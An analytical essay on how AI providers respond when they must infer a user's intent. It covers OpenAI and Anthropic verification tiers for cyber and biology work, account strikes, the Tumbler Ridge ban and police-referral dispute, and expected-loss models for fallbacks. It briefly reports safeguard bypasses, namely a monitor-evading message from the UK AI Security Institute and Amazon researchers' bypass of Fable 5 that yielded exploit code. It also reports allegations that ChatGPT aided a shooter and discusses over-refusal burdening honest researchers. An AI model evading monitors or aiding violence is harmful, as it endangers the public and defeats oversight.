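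Counting failed attempts by account helps against attackers who keep trying. In about ten hours, the UK's AI Security Institute wrote a single message that got past the monitor. Given up to 200 attempts per task, it succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden tasks. If an attacker needs dozens of attempts, the account will show a pattern of failures that checking each request separately would miss. According to the system card, OpenAI records strikes against each account and refers some high-risk cases to human reviewers, who consider the potential harm and the user's apparent intent. False positives add to the reviewers' queue and can delay the discovery of a real attacker, much as routine requests delayed Waymo's remote assistants during the blackout.

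### One user and the whole organisation

Many people use OpenAI's models through another company's product. All of that company's traffic may reach OpenAI from one account, so one customer's conduct can count against the company's other customers.

To prevent this, the company can attach a safety identifier to each request, a code unique to each user. Suppose a programming service has 5,000 users and one repeatedly asks for help breaking into other people's servers. Without identifiers, OpenAI may revoke the whole service's access to the model for seven days, but with them it may restrict only that user, after human review and warnings.

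An identifier separates users but does not verify who they are. If the programming service lets anyone open a free account, the restricted user can return under a new one with a clean record. The system also relies on the service to assign identifiers properly, though the service has a good reason to do so because it could otherwise lose access for all 5,000 users.

### What verification unlocks, including on Astra

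OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) justifies verification on the grounds that defenders and attackers are hard to tell apart by their requests. The programme originally asked individuals to verify their identity, while companies could request access for a whole team.

In August 2026, OpenAI divided the programme, now also called Daybreak, into two levels, as The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels* reports. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, and Daybreak Red adds authorised attacks. The current rules from OpenAI give the newest general models to Blue members only with the safeguards that apply to everyone:

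| Models | Unverified | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

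Individuals can apply only for Blue. A researcher who passes every check therefore gets the same treatment on Astra as someone who has never applied, and has to use an older model to benefit. OpenAI says it is working on reducing refusals on Astra for Blue members.

Approved members must still switch Daybreak on, and the setting in the Codex app is off by default. This limits the damage if an agent doing ordinary work ends up carrying out an attack. Even with the setting on, a request may be blocked or sent to a fallback model, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, which does not name the model.

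### A penetration tester sends one request

Suppose a bank hires a penetration tester, who attacks systems with the owner's permission, to check its website for a recently published flaw. The tester asks GPT-5.5 to write a working exploit and document it. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows replies to a very similar request at different levels of access.

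An unverified tester may get a notice that the chat was flagged, with advice to rephrase the request or apply for trusted access. Or the model may decline to write the exploit but offer a tool that finds affected software versions, rules for detecting an attack, or instructions for fixing the flaw. This partial answer could show the bank whether it runs the vulnerable software, but not whether its other defences would stop an attack.

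When the same request comes from a verified account, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit, a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, and instructions.

The tester then asks the model to run the exploit against a live server. Verified GPT-5.5 declines and offers to help check systems the tester owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model that OpenAI was then offering to a small group of defenders, writes a program to attack the live server and tests it on the practice server. OpenAI said this model was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so the main difference was which requests it would carry out.

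Under the current rules, this tester would need Daybreak Red for the second request. A freelancer would normally be ineligible, no matter how experienced, but an employee of an approved testing company could get it.

The model can't tell from either request whether the bank gave permission. A verified tester could name a competitor's server instead, and the model would have no reliable way to find out. For agents that can take such actions, OpenAI advises developers to check each tool call against the agreed scope of the test, and to block the action if no reviewer is available. A list of servers the bank has approved would make it possible to check for permission, which the tester's passport doesn't establish.

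### Evidence about the person

Verification changes the odds rather than revealing what someone intends. Let *p* be the share of applicants who would misuse the extra help. If a fraction *m* of them pass verification, along with a fraction *h* of the honest applicants, the odds that an approved person is a misuser are

*(m/h) · p/(1 − p)*

Suppose 100 of 100,000 applicants would misuse the model. If 5% of the misusers and 80% of the honest applicants pass, 5 misusers and 79,920 honest people get access. The odds of misuse fall by a factor of 16, from 1 in 999 to about 1 in 16,000. By the comparison used earlier for OpenAI's output rules, a provider could then justify a full answer even if the harm from one misuser were about 16,000 times the benefit to one honest user.

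In the same calculation, 19,980 honest people have no access, and five misusers can now get working exploits instead of general guidance. These numbers are invented, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the actual rates.

Most of the benefit probably comes from accountability. Someone who has shown a passport has more to lose from an attack that investigators can trace to the account, and cannot as easily return after a ban. Identity checks are therefore a stronger deterrent to a criminal who fears arrest than to one using a stolen identity, or to an employee who turns against their employer after passing the checks. OpenAI's list of remaining risks includes malicious people who pass, mistakes by the company that checks identities, and banned users who come back under new names.

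Because a verified account is also worth stealing, OpenAI requires individual members to use a physical security key and disables password sign-in on their accounts. Existing members had until 1 October 2026 to comply. Members who remove the protection can lose access and have to verify again.

Identity checks need to be combined with ongoing monitoring. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) makes this argument for AI tools in biology by analogy with banks, which verify a customer's identity and then monitor the account for suspicious payments. An initial identity check cannot detect a researcher whose requests drift towards misuse over the following months. The paper proposes that research institutions vouch for their scientists, while the provider screens the biological sequences its model generates and looks for behaviour that does not match the declared research. OpenAI similarly continues to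 monitor verified users and removes those who frequently seek harmful actions.

### When an honest person cannot verify

OpenAI excludes people under 18 from individual access, and Daybreak is unavailable in some regions. Applicants need a paid plan, a compatible key and an accepted identity document. If the check fails and the system doesn't allow another attempt, support staff cannot override the decision or explain the checks behind it. Someone affected by a false positive may therefore be unable to correct it, for a reason unrelated to their conduct.

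The verification system has also had a technical fault, and OpenAI removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. "This was our error," the company told those users, who had to apply again under the current requirements with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI does not say how many people were affected or whether the fault had let in people who should have failed verification.

### Anthropic's two programmes

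Anthropic asks for more evidence about a person's job and grants access in finer steps. According to its *Cyber Verification Program*, its cybersecurity programme had one level until October 2026 and now has three. The table also includes the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic offers to organisations when its safeguards interrupt their legitimate biology work.

| Programme and level | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
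|---|---|---|
| Cyber: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, testing whether a vulnerability is real |
| Cyber: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits |
| Cyber: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users, reviewed with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
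| Life Sciences | Verified life sciences organisations | Anthropic's most capable models for internal research and development |

For Defense Access, an individual shows a photo identity document, describes their security work and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team Access also requires proof of the applicant's role. An established testing firm can offer a recognised accreditation or a public credit for finding a vulnerability. A small firm with neither needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and a recent document from a client. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This is better evidence of a legitimate purpose than a passport, although Anthropic still relies on the team's word for each test.

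Anthropic's lowest level includes its newest Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, so an independent researcher gets looser safeguards on a leading model. OpenAI does not yet offer independent researchers the same with Astra. Neither company approves individuals for penetration testing. Anthropic also requires a testing firm to get separate approval before using Claude on its clients' systems, so the bank's tester would need to work for a firm with both approvals.

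Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports how much difference the access level makes in practice. Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multistage cyber operations five times each.

| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 |
| Defense | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team | 0 | 34 |

The 16 Red Team failures came from the model's limits, since no safeguard stopped it. The four operations completed under Defense Access suggest that this level does not fully separate defence from attack, though Anthropic may consider some of those steps legitimate there. The test contains only offensive operations, so it does not measure how often the safeguards still interrupt a verified defender. Anthropic warns members to expect some wrongful blocks.

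Every access level forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with stated malicious intent, even from a verified user. Each verification covers only one subject, so a penetration tester with Red Team Access who asks about virology is subject to the same biology safeguards as anyone else.

The life sciences programme restores the capabilities that the drug designer lost when diverted from Fable 5, provided that the designer's employer qualifies. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the model as the company's most capable for both cybersecurity and life sciences, and vetted organisations can use it through the two programmes. But Anthropic describes the life sciences programme only as a route for organisations, whereas an independent security researcher can apply for Defense Access individually. This difference fits the company's view that a single successful biological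 attack could be catastrophic, but it most disadvantages scientists who have no institutional affiliation.

Organisations can also be refused verification for reasons other than their own conduct. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers whether a government could compel an applicant to hand over its access, and takes more care with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are reasonable concerns about who might gain a dangerous ability, but they mean that a well-run security firm may be refused because of the country it works in, and its staff then face the same safeguards as an anonymous user.

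## The Tumbler Ridge account ban and the decision not to call the police

An account ban takes a tool away from a suspected hacker, but it may not make someone who writes about shooting people any less dangerous. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user for violent content and, after an internal debate, did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the same user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in the small Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at its secondary school, and then killed herself.

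### From the flag to the ban

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, gave the company's official explanation in a letter to Canada's artificial intelligence minister 16 days after the attack. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI found a violation and closed the account, but made no referral because it did not find "credible and imminent planning".

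A breach of OpenAI's usage policies was enough for a ban, but a referral to the police required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". That wording is the company's, as quoted in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* by Edelson, a law firm representing people who are suing OpenAI. A credible plan for an attack eight months away would not meet this standard because the attack would not be imminent.

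Mother Jones (2026) reports that a group of employees debated whether to notify the police and that company leaders decided against it. At every stage, the lawsuits allege more than OpenAI's own account includes.

| Stage | OpenAI's account | What the lawsuits allege |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | The system detected a breach of the usage policies | It flagged "gun violence activity and attack planning" |
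| Human review | Reviewers considered a police referral as well as a ban | The safety team recommended a referral |
| Decision | The case fell short of the threshold for a referral | Leaders vetoed the referral and put the company's reputation first |
| After the ban | The user had a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attack | She was able to register again |

These allegations come from complaints described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). The complaints also claim that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision. No court has yet resolved the dispute.

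The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026).

Outsiders can't easily judge the June decision, because OpenAI is trying to keep the messages private. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) describes conversations about firearms and violence that continued until February 2026. It relies on chat history that its reporter reviewed and on unnamed sources. The exchanges it dates to September 2025 and later took place after the ban, so they are better evidence of OpenAI's failure to notice the second account than of what reviewers could see in June.

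### What the ban changed

OpenAI's ban ended the service on one account but did not remove the danger, because it did nothing about the user's state of mind, her access to guns or the people she talked to elsewhere. Similarly, when Waymo suspended its service during the San Francisco blackout, its stalled cars still blocked the streets.

The ban also ended OpenAI's view of that account, which matters for the imminence test. Suppose that in June a user writes to a chatbot about carrying out an attack, and in January settles on a date and would have mentioned it to the chatbot. If the provider bans the account in June, it never receives the January message, and its decision about calling the police rests on the earliest and weakest evidence from that account. A provider that bans someone for discussing violence therefore has little reason to treat "not yet imminent" as grounds for waiting.

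The user kept talking to ChatGPT through her second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned people who came back, but O'Leary writes that the company discovered the account only after the user's name became public. O'Leary does not say whether the automated system for detecting possible violence flagged any conversations on the account. She promises periodic reviews of that system's thresholds, so they may have been set too high.

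Keeping the first account open would also have been risky. OpenAI would have kept serving someone it suspected of violent intentions, relying on the model to withhold anything useful for violence. Its reviewers would also have had to keep reading private messages, including those of many harmless people. The last row of this table is a hypothetical alternative.

| Response | What the user loses | What the provider can still learn | Who else learns of the concern |
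|---|---|---|---|
| Ban only | The account | Nothing, unless it recognises a new account | Nobody |
| Ban and police referral | The account | Whatever the police choose to share | The police |
| Restricted account under human review | Help with violent subjects | What the user writes later | Nobody, unless reviewers decide to refer |

A restricted account makes the most sense when the evidence is worrying but too weak for a police referral. It requires reviewers with time to read the user's later messages. Without them, the provider keeps serving a possible attacker and gains nothing.

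### What a referral might have changed

Nobody can show that a call to the police would have prevented the attack. Officers had already visited the household several times over Van Rootselaar's mental health, most recently in spring 2025. On one visit in the two years before the attack, they seized firearms, which they later returned to the lawful owner.

Accounts conflict over whether she used one of those guns. In February the RCMP said it had never seized the main firearm used at the school or the shotgun believed to have been used at the home. In November, lawyers for an alleged co-conspirator claimed in a court filing that the police had seized and returned a gun that she then used at the school, according to Global News' *Court filing claims RCMP allegedly returned gun*. No court has tested the claim. The RCMP told Global News that a publication ban prevented it from saying more.

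Given this history, officers who had already visited the home might have filed OpenAI's report and done nothing new. Or, if the report had reached them in time, learning that she was writing about gun violence might have changed their decision about returning the guns. The effect would also have depended on how much of the conversation OpenAI sent.

Other people may have had warnings too. *Roommates agree to supervise alleged B.C. mass shooting co-conspirator if released* (Charlebois, 2026) reports that Van Rootselaar exchanged nearly 74,000 texts with the alleged co-conspirator, who has pleaded not guilty and is due to stand trial in December 2027. Her lawyers say that prosecutors have misconstrued the texts. They also say that Van Rootselaar had shared violent fantasies with other people as well as with ChatGPT, and that nobody alerted the police. OpenAI may have been unusual only in formally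 considering whether to alert them.

### What OpenAI changed

In her letter, O'Leary describes looser criteria for contacting the police. Reviewers now recognise that a user may pose an imminent risk even if the user has not discussed a target, a means and a time in the chat. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised a direct contact with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and referrals to local support services when it knows a user's location.

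In April 2026 OpenAI still stated its rule as notifying the police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" (Michigan Public, 2026), so the main change is in the evidence that can satisfy the rule. A reviewer may now infer that violence is close from the general pattern of a user's messages, whereas an explicit plan seems to have carried more weight before. OpenAI also emphasised patterns over single messages in a blog post quoted by Engadget's *Families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims sue OpenAI*.

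O'Leary says that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account under the new criteria. That is easy to say now that everybody knows the outcome. A better test would have reviewers apply the new criteria to a sample of old bans, including this one, without knowing what any of the users did later. The number of harmless users they chose to refer would show the downside of the new criteria.

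O'Leary dates the work with outside experts to "several months" before her letter, so at least some of the revision probably came before the attack. She does not mention applying the new criteria to accounts OpenAI had already banned. Reopening every old case might have been impractical, but a case that employees had argued over should have been easy to find. Whenever a provider lowers its threshold, it should at least re-examine the cases that narrowly missed the old one.

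### The official response

Canadian ministers met OpenAI two weeks after the attack and demanded changes to its safety practices. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. David Eby, then premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

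Families and survivors began suing in California that month, and 30 more lawsuits followed in September. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that Eby blamed the new cases on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation.

The province and the local school district then filed their own suit. They want damages, a replacement school, the chat logs and safety changes to ChatGPT, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. In their complaint, they also criticise the Model Spec, OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave, for telling ChatGPT to "assume best intentions" without first asking the user to clarify an unclear purpose. They add that OpenAI did not include an explicit "red line" against violence until December 2025, six months after the ban.

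McIntyre (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI and Altman asked a federal judge on 18 November 2026 to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. They argue that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games, and that they had no duty to warn the police. The first argument concerns only what ChatGPT wrote. Even if it succeeds, a court would still have to decide whether the people who read the user's messages should have warned someone.

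British Columbia's privacy commissioner is separately investigating how ChatGPT used personal information in its responses, including whether those responses could influence behaviour. The office asked OpenAI for information in February, opened an investigation in June after the company did not comply, and in September ordered it to produce documents. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order, as The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports.

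The provincial government has since lost an election. Its departing attorney general, Niki Sharma, urged the incoming premier, Lorne Doerkson, to continue the lawsuit and keep pressing the federal government to change the Criminal Code, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026).

### The case for a lower threshold

The families, the survivors and the province argue that OpenAI should have called the police, and some of the company's own reviewers reportedly agreed at the time. The province points out that OpenAI had the user's name, email address and IP addresses, which gave an approximate location. OpenAI's privacy policy already allowed it to share such data with authorities to protect the public, but did not require it to.

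Police can also check things that a chatbot company can't. A reviewer in California who reads a violent fantasy can't look up past police visits to the user's home or find out whether there are guns in it, but police may be able to. This favours referring a case to police while it is still uncertain, because they are better placed to resolve the uncertainty.

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, bases his claim on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT had become something like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. This reply may succeed in law, but it does not address the moral argument, which depends on what the company knew. The comparison is weaker in another respect, because a therapist can question a patient over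 many sessions before deciding whether a threat is real, while OpenAI's reviewers had only the messages.

### The case against

OpenAI's main objection is privacy. O'Leary writes that hundreds of millions of people use its products, the vast majority of them responsibly. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy calls automatic reporting "more complicated than it sounds" in its introduction to *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?*, an interview with Meredith Whittaker, the president of the encrypted messaging service Signal. Signal does not collect its users' data, so it has no conversations to review and accepts that some illegal activity will go unseen.

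A lower threshold would also produce more false reports. Novelists, people who play violent games and teenagers showing off can write things that look like plans for violence. A needless police visit may frighten them and can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. In some countries a report could expose a user to punishment for writing that is lawful elsewhere, which is a reason to vary the rules by country.

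Fear of being reported might also discourage people from telling a chatbot about violent thoughts they want to control. The chatbot could have calmed them or directed them toward help. This harm is hard to measure because there is no record of the conversations people avoid.

A simple calculation shows how these considerations interact. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged user will carry out an attack, *e* the chance that a referral would prevent it, *H* the harm of the attack and *C* the harm of a needless report. A referral does more good than harm on average if

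*peH > (1 − p)C*

Suppose that an attack is 10,000 times as harmful as a needless report and that the police would prevent one in five of the attacks referred to them. A referral is then worthwhile if the probability of an attack is above about 1 in 2,000, which is far below what people would normally call an imminent danger.

But the chance of prevention, *e*, depends on how many reports the police receive, because police forces can run short of capacity just as Waymo's remote assistants did. If the police can properly investigate only one report in ten, chosen at random, *e* falls from 20% to 2% and the break-even probability rises to about 1 in 200. The real loss should be smaller because the police would not choose at random, but a provider that sends everything it flags leaves them to do most of the sorting.

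Plaintiffs' lawyers allege that OpenAI stayed silent because reporting one such case would mean reporting thousands more, according to *Canada kiện OpenAI vì không báo cáo dấu hiệu vụ thảm sát* in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. If the allegation is true, the volume is a real difficulty, but it would call for human reviewers to sort the cases and would not justify reporting none.

OpenAI's June 2025 threshold for contacting the police was probably too high. Requiring an imminent threat makes sense when deciding whether to force entry to a home immediately, but OpenAI was deciding whether to pass on a warning just before it closed the account. The strong arguments against automatic reporting favour having people choose which cases to refer to the police, and some of those people reportedly wanted to refer this one.

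### Users at risk of harming themselves

OpenAI responds differently when the person in danger is the user. Its published rule for notifying the police mentions only harm to others. In August 2025 the company said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are unusually private. Instead, the model is supposed to continue the conversation, try to calm the user and suggest a crisis line or other support.

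In September 2025 OpenAI announced that, whichever model the user had selected, it would route conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying. Like the switch from Fable 5 to Opus, this changes the model partway through a conversation, but OpenAI wants a more careful answer, whereas Anthropic wants a less capable one.

This approach is sensible for someone who is a danger only to themselves, since a ban could remove a source of support when they most need it. But it depends on the model responding well, and continuing a conversation that the model handles badly can be worse than ending it. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025, allege that ChatGPT had information about four earlier attempts.

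Some users are a danger both to themselves and to others. Mother Jones reports that Van Rootselaar discussed both suicide and violence with ChatGPT. Under OpenAI's approach to self-harm, ChatGPT would have kept talking with her, but OpenAI banned her under its approach to threats against others. A provider can reduce this conflict by listing local crisis services in its ban notices, which takes almost no effort and doesn't help an attacker. O'Leary promises to emphasise de-escalation both for users in distress and for those pursuing prohibited behaviour, which suggests that OpenAI now wants some of the same support to reach both groups.

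### Counting bans, appeals and referrals

O'Leary's letter commits OpenAI to working on transparency about its reports to the police, but does not give the number of referrals, bans, appeals or reversals. The number of successful appeals would be useful, though easy to misread. If a provider banned 10,000 accounts for violent content and 100 of 500 appeals succeeded, it would have reversed 20% of the appealed bans but only 1% of all bans. Neither figure is the true error rate, because many users, whether rightly or wrongly banned, will open another account instead of appealing.

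A user who does not know about a police referral can't appeal it. Even a successful appeal of the ban would not withdraw information that the police already have. This is a reason to have people review a referral more carefully than a ban, even if both begin with the same flag.

The lawsuits also allege that OpenAI sent banned users instructions for regaining access after 30 days, according to An ninh Thủ đô. The claim needs better evidence than a secondhand report of a complaint. If it is accurate, the ban was closer to the temporary suspensions that OpenAI uses for suspected hacking, and the company should have expected some banned users to return.

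To set a threshold, a provider would need to know how many flagged users its reviewers examined, how many they referred, and what the police found. The police findings would help it estimate both *p* and *e*, but only the police can supply them. OpenAI's new contacts with Canadian police would therefore be more useful if the police also told the company which reports had been worth making.

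## What makes a fallback safe when intent is inferred

The table compares the eight cases.

| Case | What the system detected | Observable? | Fallback | Who bore its cost | Could anyone undo it? | What remained dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated lane keeping | Bad weather, road works, a fault or an unavailable driver | Yes | A request to take over, then a stop | The occupants and following traffic | Yes, the driver restarts the system | A car stopped in a live lane |
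| Cruise crash | A collision, recorded as a side impact | Yes, but the software misread it | Pulling over | The pedestrian | No | A car moving with a person beneath it |
| Waymo blackout | Dark traffic signals | Yes | Waiting for a remote assistant | Other road users and emergency patients | The stops, but not the delays | Blocked junctions and emergency routes |
| Single-subject chatbot | An off-topic question | Yes, from the text | A refusal or redirection | Users with a harmless question | Yes, the user can ask elsewhere | Very little |
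| Safe completion | Too much dangerous detail in a reply | The detail, but not the purpose | A partial answer | Honest experts | Partly, through other sources | Harmless pieces that a user can combine |
| Claude Fable 5 | A restricted subject, such as virology | The subject, but not the purpose | A weaker model | Researchers in those fields | Yes, the user can select Fable again | The weaker model's own abilities |
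| OpenAI's cybersecurity checks | Repeated signs of hacking | The activity, but not the purpose | A weaker model, a seven-day loss of access or a ban | Security researchers, sometimes whole organisations | Usually | Attackers with new or stolen accounts |
| Tumbler Ridge | Violent messages | The words, but not the intention | A ban without a police referral | Possibly the victims, if a referral would have helped | The ban, but not the deaths | The user, who opened another account |

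In the driving cases and the single-subject chatbot case, someone can find out afterwards whether the detection was correct. Cruise's software recorded the wrong point of impact, but engineers later worked out the right one. In the last four cases, a reviewer can read every word and still not know the user's purpose, so the provider has to choose a fallback based on how likely each purpose is.

### How much a flag proves

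Let *b* be the share of users who are malicious, *d* the share of malicious users that a classifier flags, and *f* the share of honest users it flags by mistake. The probability that a flagged user is malicious is

*p = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)*

Suppose a service has a million users and 1 in 10,000 is malicious. Its classifier flags 90% of the malicious users and 1% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 90 of the 100 malicious users and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones, which makes *p* about 0.9%. Although a flag raises the odds that a user is malicious 90-fold, more than 99% of flagged users are honest.

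It is easy to assume that a classifier with a 90% catch rate is right about 90% of the people it flags. This mistake, called the base-rate fallacy, ignores how rare malicious users are to begin with. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, examined its effect on software that detects break-ins to computer systems. He showed that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate limits the performance of such software. The same is true here:

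| Classifier | Malicious users flagged | Honest users flagged | *p* for a flagged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Catches every malicious user | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| Makes a tenth as many false positives | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| Has a wider safety margin | 99 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

Cutting false positives makes each flag about nine times as informative, while catching the last ten malicious users hardly changes how informative a flag is. A wider safety margin catches more malicious users but makes each flag weaker evidence of malicious intent.

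The base rate matters as much as the classifier, and providers rarely know it. With the original classifier, *p* would be 8.3% if 1 user in 1,000 were malicious, but 0.09% if 1 in 100,000 were.

### Choosing the action with the smallest expected loss

Each possible response leaves a malicious user able to do some harm, *H*, and imposes some cost, *C*, on a legitimate user. The expected loss from a response is

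*L = pH + (1 − p)C*

The values of *H* and *C* in the next table are invented. One unit is the loss to a legitimate user from getting a somewhat worse answer.

| Response | Remaining harm *H* | Legitimate cost *C* | Expected loss at *p* = 0.9% | Best when *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 10,000 | 0 | 89.2 | Below 0.01% |
| Weaker model | 1,000 | 1 | 9.9 | 0.01% to 2% |
| Refusal | 800 | 5 | 12.1 | 2% to 24% |
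| Suspension | 500 | 100 | 103.6 | Above 24% |

The boundaries come from comparing neighbouring responses. If the milder one has values *H*₁ and *C*₁ and the stricter one *H*₂ and *C*₂, the stricter response is better when

*p/(1 − p) > (C*₂ *− C*₁*)/(H*₁ *− H*₂*)*

A stricter response is justified only if the odds of malice exceed the extra loss to a legitimate user divided by the extra harm prevented. A legitimate user loses 4 more units from a refusal than from the weaker model's answer, and refusing prevents 200 more units of harm, so the odds must exceed 4/200, a probability of about 2%. The threshold odds are 1/9,000 for switching from a full answer to the weaker model and 95/300 for moving from refusal to suspension.

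For a flagged user, with *p* at 0.9%, the weaker model is the best choice. For an unflagged user, *p* is about 0.001%, so the best choice is a full answer. The total for all million users shows how much the fallback matters:

| Policy for flagged users | Loss from flagged users | Loss from the 10 missed malicious users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Refusal | 122,000 | 100,000 | 222,000 |
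| Suspension | 1,045,000 | 100,000 | 1,145,000 |

Without a classifier, everyone would get a full answer and the total loss would be 1,000,000. Suspending every flagged user would therefore be worse than having no classifier, because the losses to 9,999 honest people would exceed all the harm prevented.

The choice of fallback also affects how sensitive the classifier should be. With the wider safety margin, the total falls to about 159,000 if flagged users get the weaker model, but rises to about 339,000 if they get a refusal. These totals support Anthropic's decision to combine a wide margin with a model switch. A provider whose only fallback was refusal would do better with the narrower margin.

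### When the best choice changes

Switching to the weaker model makes sense only if it is much less dangerous than the original. If it left 3,000 units of harm possible instead of 1,000, refusal would become the better choice once *p* passed 0.18%, so a flagged user at 0.9% should be refused. For that user, switching stops being the best response once the weaker model's remaining harm exceeds about 1,240, which could happen as fallback models improve.

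Switching also helps little when the original model adds almost nothing to what people can already get. In June 2026, Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. For one of them, it also wrote code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic reports that all eight other models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If the possible harm with a full answer were 1,100 units instead of 10,000, diverting the request would be worthwhile only when *p* was above 1%, so the user at 0.9% should get a full answer.

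When Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July, it added a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. By Anthropic's account, the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, so the classifier probably prevented little harm to offset its extra false positives.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating such bypasses, which would make the remaining harm easier to estimate. The scale rates bypasses by how much more they let someone do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack they work for, how much effort they take to use, and how easily others could find them. The first criterion is the most relevant to choosing a fallback, because a provider can prevent only the harm that its own model adds.

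Whether suspension is the best choice depends heavily on how much a wrongful ban harms the user. Losing access may merely annoy a hobbyist, but a company that has built its product on the model may have to shut that product down. If that harm is 1,000 units instead of 100, suspension is better than refusal only when *p* is above 77%. Suspension is also a worse choice if banned users can easily return, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did. If a ban prevents no more harm than a refusal, it is never the best choice, however strong the evidence.

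This calculation depends on values that nobody knows. If *H* is large enough, such as the harm from an engineered pandemic, almost any biology request would justify a restriction. The method can still expose disagreements. Someone who wants to suspend every flagged user must believe at least one of three debatable claims: that flags are much more reliable than 0.9%, that wrongful bans do little harm, or that bans prevent much more harm than refusals do.

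A provider can also revise its estimates over time, using indicators like those Loba and colleagues propose for trucks. One could be the share of suspended users whom reviewers later clear. If that share were much higher than expected, the provider would need a more precise classifier or a milder fallback.

### Where the driving analogy holds

The calculation supports graded fallbacks like those in vehicles, with the response becoming stricter as the evidence of malice grows. *OpenAI's Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes a very mild response, in which the user waits longer while another automated check runs. If the check finds that the answer is safe, the answer continues. This is similar to a car slowing down while it identifies what is ahead.

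As in the Cruise crash, grading responses does not help if the diagnosis is wrong. A provider that mistakes a malware analyst for a criminal will choose the wrong response even from a well-designed scale.

Language models also need exits to be predicted before they happen, since a provider has to catch a dangerous answer before the user reads it. With agents, the provider has to check an action before the tool call, because refusing later cannot recall an email or restore a deleted file. But a person's behaviour is harder to predict reliably than the end of a motorway, which is marked on a map. Someone who asks three basic questions about network security may never ask a fourth. Acting earlier therefore prevents more harm but also affects more people who would have done nothing wrong.

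Brettin and colleagues propose that a vehicle operate only where its fallback works, and this is the most useful idea to borrow. A language model provider following this rule would offer an ability publicly only when it had an acceptable response to uncertain requests for that ability. Anthropic did roughly this when it launched Fable 5 with almost all of biology blocked. As in driving, the rule also excludes many uses that would have gone well.

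Brettin and colleagues propose a dedicated stopping system, and its counterpart for a language-model agent is software that blocks forbidden tool calls regardless of what the model writes.

They also describe a vehicle near a limit, such as a maximum humidity of 90%, which could repeatedly leave and re-enter its domain as conditions vary slightly. A conversation near the edge of a restricted subject could similarly alternate between two models. Claude stays on Opus until the user selects Fable again, so the conversation does not switch back and forth automatically.

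### Where the analogy fails

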